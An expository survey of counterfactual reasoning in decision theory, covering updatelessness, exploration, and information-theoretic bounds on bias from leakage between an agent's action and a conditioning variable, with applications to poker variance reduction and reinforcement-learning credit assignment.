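An *updateless* agent would pay, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin landed. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two reasons for acting this way. In *all-upside* cases, the agent gains from the updateless policy without losing in any other outcome. In *mixed-upside* cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the agent accepts a loss in one outcome for a gain in another. Stiennon's agent handles only the all-upside type. The post suggests that the two types may need different mechanisms, because all-upside cases seem to allow good general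 guarantees while mixed-upside cases require messier compromises.

Those compromises are harder to specify when the coin is mathematical, for example when Omega pays if some distant digit of π is even. To pay, the agent has to set aside what it knows about the digit. But if it sets aside too much mathematics, it can no longer understand the problem and may do something arbitrary. According to the post, there is no obvious way to decide how much the agent should set aside.

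The case for paying is also less obvious once Omega can come back. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Omega returns a week later with the same request and explains that it has used the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal probability, so the calculation is the same. An agent that always follows this prior would pay $100 every week because of a toss it knows it lost.

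### Whether exploration is a hack

When Stiennon introduced the environment, one reader objected that exploration is a hack. This reader thought a good decision theory should need only the uncertainty that an agent naturally has because it hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any option. Another reader pointed out that nearly all algorithms for the *multi-armed bandit* problem explore. In that problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs. The reply was that exploring a slot machine provides information for later rounds, whereas an agent that faces a choice only once would explore just so that its estimates are defined. Another participant agreed that exploration is a hack but thought this was a separate question from how to form counterfactuals, and was content to rely on exploration for now.

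Natural uncertainty would solve the problem of zero probabilities, but it wouldn't guarantee that the agent's unusual actions are independent of the state. An agent that hasn't finished thinking may be more likely to take an unusual action in some states than in others. Conditioning on that action would then give the agent evidence about the state, as with the agent that takes the better action only when cosmic rays have damaged it. In Stiennon's theorems, the exploration variable is independent of the state by construction, so the forced actions work like a randomised trial. A replacement for exploration would have to supply this independence in some other way.

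### Regression and conditional predictions

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different way to value the actions of a program that randomises. In each world the agent considers possible, the program takes action a with some probability pₐ and has an average utility u. Valuing a by averaging u over the worlds, weighted by pₐ, would not work, because with only one possible world it gives every action the same value, u, whatever the actions do.

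Kosoy instead chooses a value vₐ for each action so that the weighted sum of the values predicts the program's utility as closely as possible. The values minimise

E[ (u − Σ pₐ · vₐ)² ], with the inner sum taken over the actions a.

This is ordinary linear regression. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the program takes action a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, and its average utility is 9.4. In the other, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, and its average utility is 5.2. The regression gives 10 for a and 4 for b, which fit both worlds exactly. The simple weighted averages for a and b are 8.64 and 5.67.

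The regression has a unique solution only if the action probabilities vary enough between worlds, a condition analogous to positivity. When every pₐ is 0 or 1, the result is the ordinary conditional expectation. Kosoy extends the method to reasoners with limited computing power and proves that their solutions agree with each other in an appropriate sense. But the regression doesn't correct for hidden common causes. If utility in the first world were 2 higher for reasons unrelated to the action, the estimates would change to 12.29 and 3.43, wrongly attributing the extra utility to a.

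Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, keeps the logical inductor (also called a Garrabrant inductor) but changes what its traders do. Each trader receives a possible action as an input and bets on what would be true if the agent took it. This produces a separate set of beliefs for each action, which the agent uses to calculate expected utilities. Once the agent takes an action, the scheme scores the traders only on their bets for that action.

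Benson-Tilsen presents the scheme as a baseline and expects that it probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals. As in the 5-and-10 problem, no trader loses money on a false prediction about an action that the agent avoids.

### Agents that use their actions as evidence

Recent work on reflective oracles has mostly built agents that learn from the connection between their actions and their beliefs about the world, rather than removing that connection.

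Much of this work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight, but it treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it predicts. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to define an agent that predicts its actions and observations together. This agent chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, given everything that has happened so far and the action itself.

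One advantage of an agent predicting its own behaviour is that it can learn when its actions are not fully under its control. Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms because it plans to behave properly next time. A self-predicting agent can learn to stay out.

The agent never conditions on an event of probability zero, because its prior gives every finite history positive probability. But these probabilities can become very small, and Wyeth leaves open what happens then. In an example called *sink or swim*, an agent that swims well wants to reach another island. It isn't certain that it would choose to swim once it was in the water, so it may never jump in and find out. Wyeth had announced a theorem that an agent with enough trust in its own future choices is nearly optimal,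 but a later correction marks it as broken because the agent may undervalue actions that it doesn't take. Elsewhere, Wyeth gets accurate estimates by assuming that the environment sometimes replaces the agent's action at random, and acknowledges that this makes the agent explore without choosing to.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to several agents. If two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, so both may cooperate. The paper also proves that a prior favouring simple worlds always implies positive mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, because a world that contains similar agents has a shorter description.

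Under such a prior, an agent can't assume that its whole environment is independent of its actions. To use Stiennon's method, it would have to isolate a part that is independent. Doing so would also discard the evidence that supports cooperation, since the other copy's choice depends on the agent's own. Stiennon hoped to include the prisoner's dilemma between identical players after generalising the framework, but was unsure how the agent would perform.

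*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) addresses how much of the world such an agent must be able to model. It considers rules that predict only part of a sequence, such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it", where the other bits may follow no computable pattern. The paper compares the ideal predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. Because the reflective oracle allows hypotheses to refer to the predictor in this way, the predictor can do worse than this hypothesis only by a total amount that depends on the length of the rule. The predictor therefore learns the rule without modeling the remaining bits.

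An agent could use this to learn how utility depends on the state and the action, even if it couldn't predict which states would arise. But the guarantee covers only the sequence that actually occurs. If the agent never takes some action in a given state, it can't check what the rule implies about that action there, so it again needs to explore.

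## How the error grows when independence is only approximate

The unbiasedness proof requires Y to be exactly independent of the action, which an agent will rarely achieve. In *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, Stiennon's construction inside a logical inductor gives a Y that is only "approximately independent". An agent that tests a candidate Y against its past decisions has a limited number of decisions to test it on. In both cases Y still gives some information about the action, and this *leakage* is the mutual information I(A;Y).

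### From distance to bias

The exact formula for the bias in the agent's average estimate for action a is

bias = Σ [P(y) − P(y|a)] · E[U | A=a, Y=y].

Suppose utility lies between 0 and M. The brackets add up to zero, so the positive ones have the same total size as the negative ones. That total is the *total variation distance* between P(Y) and P(Y|a),

TV = ½ · Σ |P(y) − P(y|a)|.

It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bias is largest when a is worth M wherever the bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else, so

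|bias| ≤ M · TV.

Zamani and Skoglund (2024), in *Extended Functional Representation Lemma*, relate this distance to a guessing problem. Someone sees one value and has to guess which of two equally likely distributions it came from. The best strategy is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. At a distance of 0.1 that is 45%, close to the 50% error rate of a coin toss, but the bias can be a tenth of the range of utility.

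Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the bias, so the range of the estimates for a can replace M. In the earlier traffic-jam example, the distance was 0.1 and the estimates for route a had a range of 8, so the bound was 0.8, exactly the size of the actual bias of −0.8.

### From leakage to bias

The leakage is an average over actions:

I(A;Y) = Σ P(a) · D(a), where D(a) = Σ P(y|a) · ln[ P(y|a) / P(y) ].

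D(a) is the *relative entropy* between P(Y|a) and P(Y). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. No D(a) is negative, so if the total leakage is at most δ, then P(a) · D(a) is at most δ for each action, and D(a) is at most δ/P(a). *Pinsker's inequality* states that TV ≤ √(D/2). Combining these gives

|bias| ≤ M · √( δ / (2·P(a)) ).

| Probability of the action | Largest bias at δ = 0.0002 | Largest bias at δ = 0.000002 |
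|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.014M | 0.0014M |
| 0.1 | 0.032M | 0.0032M |
| 0.01 | 0.1M | 0.01M |
| 0.001 | 0.32M | 0.032M |

The bound scales with the square root of leakage, so the agent has to cut leakage by a factor of 100 to cut the bound by a factor of 10. The guarantee is weakest for rare actions because they contribute little to the average, so Y can carry a lot of information about whether the agent is taking a rare action even when overall leakage is low.

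The bound is nearly exact for rare actions. Suppose the agent takes a in 1% of decisions, and Y is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" half the time overall but only 40% of the time when the agent takes a. The leakage is about 0.0002 nats. If a has utility M when Y is "yes" and 0 when Y is "no", its true average utility is 0.4M, but the agent's estimates average 0.5M, an error of 0.1M.

For common actions, a simpler bound is sometimes tighter. P(Y) is a mixture that includes P(Y|a) with weight P(a), so the distance between the two distributions can't exceed 1 − P(a). The bias is therefore at most 0.01M for an action the agent takes 99% of the time, even if Y reveals the action completely.

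*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) proves a bound with the same square root for data analysis. In one of its examples, an analyst has measurements of 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene most strongly correlated with weight change. The correlation tends to be smaller when someone repeats the study, because the analyst chose the gene partly for its noise. The paper shows that the average bias of the reported result is at most σ · √(2I), where σ measures how widely each result varies and I is the mutual information between the choice and the results. When an analyst picks the largest of a set of independent normal variables, the bias approaches this bound as the number of variables grows.

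To apply this to the agent, we treat its action as the choice and its estimates for the actions as the results. For quantities within a range of M, we can take σ = M/2. The bias, averaged over actions according to how often the agent takes them, is then at most M · √(δ/2), which is 0.01M for δ = 0.0002. This average is not much help for counterfactual estimates, which the agent needs for the actions it seldom takes.

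### Small leakage can remove an estimate altogether

Low leakage doesn't guarantee positivity either. Suppose the agent takes action a in 1% of decisions. A signal appears in 1% of the decisions in which it takes another action, and never when it takes a. The leakage is only about 0.0001 nats. But when the signal appears, a has probability zero, so we have no cases for estimating a's utility given the signal.

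The bias formula now contains an undefined term, but replacing that term with any number between 0 and M changes the average by at most 0.0099M. An agent looking at the average would see nothing wrong, even though about once in every hundred decisions it would see the signal and have no estimate for a.

The estimate can also be defined but useless. If the signal appeared once in every 10,000 decisions in which the agent took action a, the agent would need about a million decisions to see the two together once.

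*Sparse Point-wise Privacy Leakage* (2026) points out that an average measure may also be unsuitable for privacy, because some individual values may reveal more than a set limit. For the agent, the solution is to limit what each value of Y can reveal.

### Limiting ratios instead of averages

Suppose that for every action a and every value y,

e^(−η) ≤ P(y|a) / P(y) ≤ e^η.

By Bayes' rule, P(a|y) = P(a) · P(y|a)/P(y), so

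P(a|y) ≥ e^(−η) · P(a).

Every action the agent might take therefore keeps a positive probability whatever it learns from Y. The limit also bounds the bias. P(y|a) differs from P(y) by at most (e^η − 1) · P(y), and adding up these differences and halving the total gives

|bias| ≤ M · (e^η − 1) / 2.

For η = 0.02, the bias is at most about 0.01M, and every action keeps at least 98% of its probability. The bound does not depend on P(a), so it is the same for an action the agent takes once in a million decisions as for one it takes half the time.

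Differential privacy uses this form of limit, where changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018, *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*).

In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain how this protects people in the United States census. Suppose a dataset contains 523 women aged 52, or 522 without the record of one called Jessie. What the exact count reveals about Jessie depends on what else an attacker knows. Differential privacy avoids the need to know this by requiring the published count to be random, so that any number is almost as likely to appear with her record as without it.

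Despite its title, Stiennon's post requires exact independence, which corresponds to η = 0. Exact independence is also a different kind of property from differential privacy. Datta and colleagues classify differential privacy as a causal property because it concerns how the output would change if someone changed only the input. Stiennon's condition is what they call an associative property, which concerns what an observer can infer about a secret from the output. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about independence in much the same way.

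For an agent, the associative condition is stricter than differential privacy in one important respect. Kifer and colleagues describe a study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and established that smoking causes cancer. An insurer can use its results to infer something about a smoker born after the study ended, but the study can't have violated that person's privacy, because it never used their data. Differential privacy permits such inferences. An agent can't make the same exception, because information about its action can bias an estimate regardless of how the agent got that information.

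Approximate differential privacy is a weaker form that lets a probability exceed the ratio limit by a small added amount. If that amount is 0.01, this form would permit the signal that never appears when the agent takes a. The agent therefore needs the original, "pure" form.

*Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) separately studies the upper limit on the ratio, which restricts how far an observation can raise the probability of a secret, and the lower limit, which restricts how far it can reduce that probability. With finitely many possible secrets, the loss measured by the upper limit is always finite, but the loss measured by the lower limit can be infinite. In the signal example, when the signal appears, the probability that the agent takes an action other than a rises from 0.99 to 1, a ratio of only 1.01, while the probability of a falls from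 0.01 to zero.

With finitely many actions, a strict enough upper limit implies a lower one. If no other action can gain more than a factor of e^η, then a must keep a probability of at least

1 − e^η · (1 − P(a)).

For an action with probability 0.01, this is positive only if η is below 0.01005. In the signal example, the upper limit equals this threshold. For an action with probability 0.0001, η must be below about 0.0001, so an agent concerned about rare actions is better off imposing the lower limit directly.

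### When the bias changes a decision

Bias matters to the agent if it changes which action looks best. Suppose E[U | A=a] exceeds E[U | A=b] by a gap g. If both biases are smaller than g/2, the average estimate for a is still higher, because a loses less than half the gap and b gains less than half. If neither action has a probability below p, Pinsker's inequality guarantees this whenever

δ < p · g² / (2M²).

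With p = 0.01, a gap of 0.2M allows a leakage of 0.0002 nats, and a gap of 0.02M allows 0.000002. An agent needs far more exact independence to tell apart two nearly equal actions, although it also loses less by choosing the wrong one.

The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary, because it allows every action's estimates to vary over the full range M. Suppose the commuter's routes a and b have true averages of 7.6 and 5.7, a gap of 1.9. The estimates for a vary over a range of 8 as Y changes, and those for b over a range of 1.

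If the commuter takes b on 1% of mornings, the bias for b is at most 0.99 · 1, and the bias for a is at most 0.01 · 8. These sum to 1.07, so no amount of leakage can change which average is higher. If the commuter takes a on 1% of mornings instead, the bias for a could be as high as 7.92. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees the ranking only if leakage is below about 0.0011 nats. So the agent should worry most about rare actions whose estimates depend heavily on Y.

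These guarantees cover averages over Y, but an agent that has observed Y=y compares actions using the estimates for that value alone. If y has probability 0.01 and the estimate for one action given y is too high by M, the average changes by only 0.01M, but the agent could still lose up to M each time it observes y.

### Approximate independence in a logical inductor

The leakage in Stiennon's construction approaches zero as k grows, because the prices of its self-referential sentences approach the intended probabilities. If P(a) stays fixed, the bound on the bias also approaches zero. But these are only limits, so they don't give a value of δ for any particular stage.

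The construction conditions on the agent exploring, which helps with rare actions. An agent that almost never two-boxes may still two-box in half of its explorations, so that P(a) in the bound is one half. A leakage of 0.0002 nats among the exploration cases then allows a bias of at most 0.014M.

Rare events again cause difficulty when the agent calculates those conditional probabilities, because dividing by a small probability of exploring magnifies any error in the prices. A designer might want to reduce exploration over time because it can lower utility, but the errors in the prices would then have to shrink faster than the exploration rate.

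Limits on ratios are even harder to guarantee. Suppose the correct price for "the agent explores, takes a, and Y=y" is 0.00001. An error of the same size could reduce that price to zero, leaving the agent with no estimate. The agent therefore needs each price to be accurate relative to its own size, not just to a fixed number of decimal places. Many prices could be tiny, since Y may have millions of values.

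### Judging independence from a finite record

An agent could instead count how often each action and each value of Y have occurred together. Chance variation makes the measured leakage positive even if the two are exactly independent. With m actions, k values of Y and n recorded decisions, it averages about

(m − 1) · (k − 1) / (2n) nats,

provided that every combination is common enough to occur many times.

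| Values of Y, with two actions | Decisions for chance leakage of 0.0002 | Decisions for chance leakage of 0.000002 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 101 | 250,000 | 25 million |
| 1,001 | 2.5 million | 250 million |

The agent would need more decisions than the table gives to confirm that the true leakage is below one of these levels, because with only the listed number of decisions, chance alone produces that much apparent leakage. Having fewer values of Y helps a great deal but may discard useful information.

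Checking positivity can take even longer. In the example of the signal that never appears with a, an agent with 10,000 recorded decisions would have no record of the two together. If the signal and the action were independent, the agent would expect about one such case, with a 37% chance of having none. The agent therefore could not reliably tell from its record whether a was impossible given the signal or merely uncommon.

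Russo and Zou's result also applies to the search for Y. If an agent tries thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the lowest measured leakage, it will probably choose one that looks more independent than it is. Russo and Zou note that the bias disappears if the analyst explores one part of the data and makes the estimate from another, statistically independent part. If the agent's past decisions are independent of each other, it could choose Y using half of its record and measure the leakage on the other half. The decisions may not be independent if the agent was learning while it made them.

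### How much information a little leakage buys

An agent might accept some leakage in return for a Y that says more about X. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, limit how much it can gain. If the leakage is at most δ, then

I(X;Y) ≤ H(X|A) + δ.

The information Y gives about X can't exceed the information it gives about X and A together. That total is the leakage, I(Y;A), plus the information Y gives about X once A is known, I(Y;X|A). The second term is at most H(X|A).

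Zamani and colleagues prove that the agent can reach this limit when X determines A. For example, suppose X has an entropy of 5 bits and determines which of two equally likely actions the agent takes. An exactly independent Y can provide 4 bits about X. Allowing 0.01 bits of leakage raises that to 4.01 bits. This small gain isn't worth the potential error, because 0.01 bits of leakage (about 0.007 nats) permits a bias of up to 0.083M even for actions this common.

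The exchange can be better when X doesn't determine A, because an exactly independent Y may then provide less information about X than H(X|A). Suppose a Newcomb predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent takes one box half the time. H(X|A) is 0.081 bits, but an exactly independent Y provides at most 0.02 bits about the contents of the box, according to the formula that Zamani and colleagues derive for this case.

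How quickly this figure rises with leakage is only partly known. *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy* (2023) describes the best achievable information as a concave, strictly increasing function of leakage that lies above the straight line from the exactly independent case to full disclosure of X. In the Newcomb example, full disclosure provides 1 bit of information and leaks 0.92 bits, so allowing 0.01 bits of leakage raises the information from 0.02 bits to at least 0.031 bits. The general limit caps it at 0.091 bits.

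Zamani and colleagues reach these rates with a method that is bad for an agent. They start with an exactly independent variable and attach a second one, which reveals the secret with probability δ/H(A) and is blank otherwise. If the secret is the agent's action, the agent has no estimate for any other action whenever the second variable isn't blank.

The agent could instead leak the same amount of information by making Y slightly informative about the action every time. With two equally likely actions and a leakage of 0.0002 nats, the two methods compare as follows.

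| | Reveal the action occasionally | Hint at it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each action given Y | 0 or 1 in one decision in 3,500, otherwise 0.5 | Always 0.49 or 0.51 |
| Decisions with a missing estimate | One in 3,500 | None |
| Largest bias | 0.00014M | 0.01M |

The bias can be about 70 times larger with hints than with occasional disclosure, if the agent fills in its missing estimates with some number between 0 and M. But with hints, the agent always has an estimate. The mutual information is the same in both cases, so an agent that controls only the mutual information has no way to choose between them.

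*Optimal Utility-Privacy Trade-off with Total Variation Distance as a Privacy Measure* (2018) instead maximises information while limiting the average total variation distance. Multiplying this average by M bounds the agent's average bias without using Pinsker's inequality. Limiting the average still permits rare values that reveal the action.

Zamani and Skoglund describe a limit that requires the sum of |P(a|y) − P(a)| over all actions to be at most ε for each value y of Y. Each action then has a probability of at least P(a) − ε/2 given any y. For an action with probability 0.01, this guarantees positivity only if ε is below 0.02. They also discuss a weighted version that multiplies the sum by P(y), but this allows a sufficiently rare value of Y to determine the action completely.

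*An Information Geometric Approach to Local Information Privacy* (2025) uses the limit closest to what the agent needs. It maximises information while restricting the ratio in both directions. It assumes that the designer cannot observe the secret, so Y must be generated from X and random noise. This assumption suits an agent that hasn't yet chosen its action.

*Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (2026) sets different leakage limits for different values of the released variable Y, and some limits can be zero. When the agent observes a value with a limit of zero, its action probabilities don't change. An agent could set the limit to zero for values of Y that might make a rare action worth taking, and allow leakage only for values at which the best action is already clear.

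## The same device in games of chance, reinforcement learning and reward design

Independence is easiest to guarantee when the random variable comes from a known random process. In a card game, everyone knows the probabilities of the next card, and the players' decisions don't change them. An analyst can therefore use the cards to work out how much of a player's result was luck.

### Removing luck from a poker result

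Luck makes poker results hard to interpret. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes an 80,000-hand match that the program Claudico lost to human professionals. Claudico lost more than 9 big blinds (a standard compulsory bet) per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Bridge tournaments reduce luck by dealing the same cards at several tables. That means reorganising the game, and people can't forget a hand and play it again from the other side. In 2006, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, gave a method that works on ordinary games. It starts with a value function V, which guesses how much a player will win from any position. For each card dealt, the analyst adds a correction to the player's winnings:

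correction = (average of V over the cards that could have come) − (V after the card that came).

In the paper's example, Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. The flop, three cards that both players share, contains two more sixes. Alice loses nine small bets, but Zinkevich and colleagues judge that she outplayed Bob, because after such an unlucky flop she would normally have lost one more big bet (equal to two small bets).

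The paper gives no values for V in this hand, so suppose they are as follows, in small bets for Alice.

| Flop | Probability | V after the flop | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good for Bob | 0.1 | −11 | +11.7 |
| Any other | 0.9 | +2 | −1.3 |

Before the flop, the average of V is 0.1 · (−11) + 0.9 · 2 = 0.7. The correction for the flop that was dealt is 0.7 + 11 = 11.7, so Alice's result becomes −9 + 11.7 = 2.7. Of this, 0.7 is the value of her position before the flop and 2 is what she saved by playing well afterwards. Similar corrections remove the luck in the other deals, including the jacks.

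The corrections average 0.1 · 11.7 − 0.9 · 1.3 = 0, so they don't change Alice's expected result. This remains true if V is a bad guess, although the corrections then remove less of the luck. If V were −5 after the flop that helps Bob, the corrections would be +6.3 and −0.7, which also average zero.

Here the flop serves as Y. Given the play so far, its probabilities don't depend on the strategies Alice and Bob follow. Alice and Bob react to the flop afterwards, as the commuter reacts to the forecast, but the correction depends only on the flop and the earlier play. The method estimates Alice's average winnings against Bob with the strategies they actually use, not what she would have won by acting differently.

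Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every unbiased estimate based on the known probabilities has this form, and that an accurate V gives the lowest variance. They contrast these estimates with judging players by how well they would have done if they had seen their opponents' cards. That method is biased because players always do better on average when they can see those cards.

For their experiments, they took V from a betting strategy written by an expert. AIVAT, a later method by Burch and colleagues, also corrects for a player's own random choices. Good poker players randomise, for example by bluffing only some of the time. An analyst who knows a program's strategy can treat a lucky choice by the program like a lucky card. AIVAT also averages over the private cards the program could have held, because an opponent who can't see those cards would have acted the same way whichever ones the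 program held.

| Match | Standard deviation of winnings | After correction | Reduction in hands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em, program against itself | 4.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 times |
| Limit hold'em, expert against program | 5.5 | 2.0 | 7.2 times |
| No-limit hold'em, program against itself (AIVAT) | 25.96 | 8.10 | About 10 times |
| No-limit hold'em, weak program against strong (AIVAT) | 26.31 | 8.30 | About 10 times |

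The limit figures are in small bets per hand and the no-limit figures are in chips, with a big blind of 2 chips. After 500 hands of the expert's match, the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert wasn't the better player was below 0.0001 with the corrected results, compared with 0.23 with the uncorrected winnings.

How much AIVAT helps depends on how accurate V is. In Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, Burch and colleagues could calculate V almost exactly for a match between two copies of the same program. The standard deviation fell by 99.8% even when they used only one copy's strategy. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, V was less accurate, and the standard deviation fell by 48% to 75%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT was even more effective for the poker program DeepStack than in the no-limit experiments above.

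### Why the value function has to come first

The corrections average zero only if the analyst chooses V before seeing the cards. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed this with 10,000 hands between the program Pluribus and human professionals. They adjusted V to minimize the variance of the corrected results on those same hands. All fourteen players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand. These results can't all be right, because one player's winnings have to come from the others, and poker players consider even a tenth of a big blind per hand an immense win rate. By adjusting V towards different goals, Kim and Sandholm could also seem to prove that each player had won and that each had lost.

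A value function fitted in this way depends on which cards were dealt, so its corrections no longer average zero. Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that makes this mistake, and they don't dispute the original analysis of Pluribus. In that analysis, Pluribus's raw result was a loss of 0.070 big blinds per hand (standard error 0.088), and AIVAT adjusted this to a win of 0.048 (standard error 0.025).

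They also propose giving less weight to hands for which V is uncertain. The weighted average has a bias of approximately

Cov(weight, corrected result) / (average weight),

which resembles the formula for the bias from a Y that depends on the action. It is zero if the weights are unrelated to the results. On the Pluribus data, weighting cut the number of hands needed by 43%, with an estimated bias much smaller than the reduction in the standard error. But that comparison is with the same estimator using equal weights, which had a larger standard error than the raw winnings. Compared with the raw winnings, the saving is about 27%.

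The idea behind duplicate bridge is also used to train game-playing programs. *OSCC* (2026) draws one set of hidden cards and one set of random numbers, then uses them to play out two different actions. Each action's average result is the same as with separate draws, but the difference between the results is less noisy if the shared luck affects both in the same direction. The designer chooses this coupling for convenience, and it requires a simulator that can replay the same deal.

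### Independence in policy gradients

A reinforcement learning program usually can't replay a situation, and it has no label for which later events were due to luck. It must infer from its rewards which of its actions helped, a problem called *credit assignment*.

Let π(a|x) be the probability that the program takes action a in state x. This rule is its policy, and training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ. The return, G, is the total reward that follows. A *policy gradient* method estimates how a small change in θ would change the expected return. For a single decision, the gradient is

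∇E[G] = E[ S · G ], where S = ∇ log π(A|X)

and ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The program makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return, so a lucky episode reinforces everything it did.

The standard remedy is to use S · (G − baseline), where the *baseline* is usually the average return from that state. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses the baseline V(X,Φ), the average return given both the state X and a summary Φ of what happened later.

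Subtracting it leaves the gradient unbiased if S · V(X,Φ) averages zero. For given values of X and Φ, that average is

V(X,Φ) · Σ P(a|X,Φ) · ∇π(a|X) / π(a|X), summed over the actions a.

If Φ is independent of the action given the state, then P(a|X,Φ) = π(a|X). These two factors cancel and leave Σ ∇π(a|X). The action probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is the derivative of a constant, which is zero. Mesnard and colleagues also prove that G − V(X,Φ) has no higher variance than G − V(X).

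Suppose a program takes a good action or a bad one with equal probability. The good action brings 1 and the bad one 0, and luck then adds or subtracts 10. With the usual parametrisation, S is 0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one, and the true gradient is 0.25. If the baseline is the average return of 0.5, the estimate from a single episode is either 5.25 or −4.75. If the baseline also includes the luck, the estimate is always 0.25.

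Now suppose Φ contains the luck and also a hint about which action the program took.

| Probability that the hint is right | Information about the action | Average gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 bits | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 |

The baseline accounts for more of the reward when Φ reveals more about the action. If Φ reveals the action completely, the program treats the whole reward as luck and stops learning. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness.

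### Training a summary that hides the action

In some problems the designer already knows which later events the action can't affect, such as another player's simultaneous move. Mesnard and colleagues wanted the program to find such information itself. They train several neural networks together:

1. A hindsight network reads the whole episode and produces Φ for each step.
2. A value network predicts the return from the state and Φ. Its errors also train the hindsight network, which makes Φ informative about the return.
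3. A classifier tries to guess the action from the state and Φ.
4. The hindsight network pays a penalty equal to the relative entropy between the policy's action probabilities and the classifier's. This is zero when Φ doesn't help the classifier.

The penalty changes only the hindsight network, because the classifier could otherwise lower the penalty by ignoring Φ. A weak classifier can leave Φ dependent on the action, since the penalty can't remove information that the classifier fails to detect.

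They also describe how to use a perfect model of the environment to get exact independence. In the model, events result from the action and some noise that is independent of it. After the episode, the program infers which values of the noise are consistent with the action and the events, and draws one at random according to its probability. That draw is independent of the action, even though the program used the action to make it. The functional representation lemma also requires knowing the action, but a program learning from a past episode already knows it.

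### The experiments and the cost of imperfect independence

In the simplest experiment, the program receives a number C between −10 and 10 and chooses a number A in the same range. Its reward is −(C − A)² plus random noise, and it then receives a signal that mixes C, A and the noise. As the noise increased, an ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while the hindsight method was largely unaffected. With very little noise, the hindsight method did slightly worse because Φ still contained some information about the action, so the program attributed part of its reward to chance when its own choice had determined nearly all of it. When Mesnard and colleagues weakened the independence penalty, performance fell sharply.

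Another task, Key-to-Door, has three rooms. In the first, the program can pick up a key, which brings no immediate reward. The second contains ten apples, and in the third the program earns 1 for opening a door if it has the key. In the high-variance version, the apples in an episode are either all worth 1 or all worth 10, so a program that collects all ten gets 10 or 100. An ordinary baseline for the first room is 55.

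| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door, ordinary baseline | 46 | −44 |
| No key, ordinary baseline | 45 | −45 |
| Key and door, hindsight baseline | 1 | 1 |
| No key, hindsight baseline | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the return minus the baseline. With the ordinary baseline, picking up the key changes the entries by 1, while chance changes them by 90. The value of an apple is independent of whether the program picks up the key, so Φ can include it, which makes the key's effect easy to see. An ordinary actor-critic method (a policy gradient with a learned baseline) needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while the hindsight method solved the task quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task.

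The last task combined up to six problems in one episode, with rewards from 2 to 100 and feedback that arrived much later. The hindsight method solved all of them within 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, actor-critic had solved only the problems with large rewards.

Mesnard and colleagues compared their method with *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), which conditions on a fixed piece of future information, either a later state or the return. This information usually depends on the action, so the method corrects for the dependence with the ratio between the action's probability before and after the information is known. The correction fails if some value of the information rules out an action, and the ratios can add variance. In the Key-to-Door tasks, both versions of Hindsight Credit Assignment did worse than the method based on independence. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that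 an inaccurate classifier harms the older method more.

### Which summary the program holds fixed

Many summaries can be independent of the action, and the program faces the same choice among them as Stiennon's agent with the coin. Mesnard and colleagues prove that V(X,Φ), split by action, gives the true counterfactual return for someone who has observed only Φ. But the proof assumes that the causal model is *faithful*, meaning that variables are independent only when the structure of the causal graph makes them so. The variable D, which records whether the guess and the coin differ, violates this assumption because the guess is a cause of D and the two are independent only because the coin is fair.

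Holding D, whether the program won, fixed gives a silly answer about a particular toss, but that doesn't matter for training a policy. Suppose the program guesses the result of a fair coin toss and earns 1 for being right. If Φ records D, the baseline equals the return and the gradient estimate is always zero, which is correct because neither guess is better on average. If Φ records the coin instead, and the program guesses each side half the time, the estimates are 0.25 or −0.25 and average zero. D gives the better baseline because its estimates have no variance.

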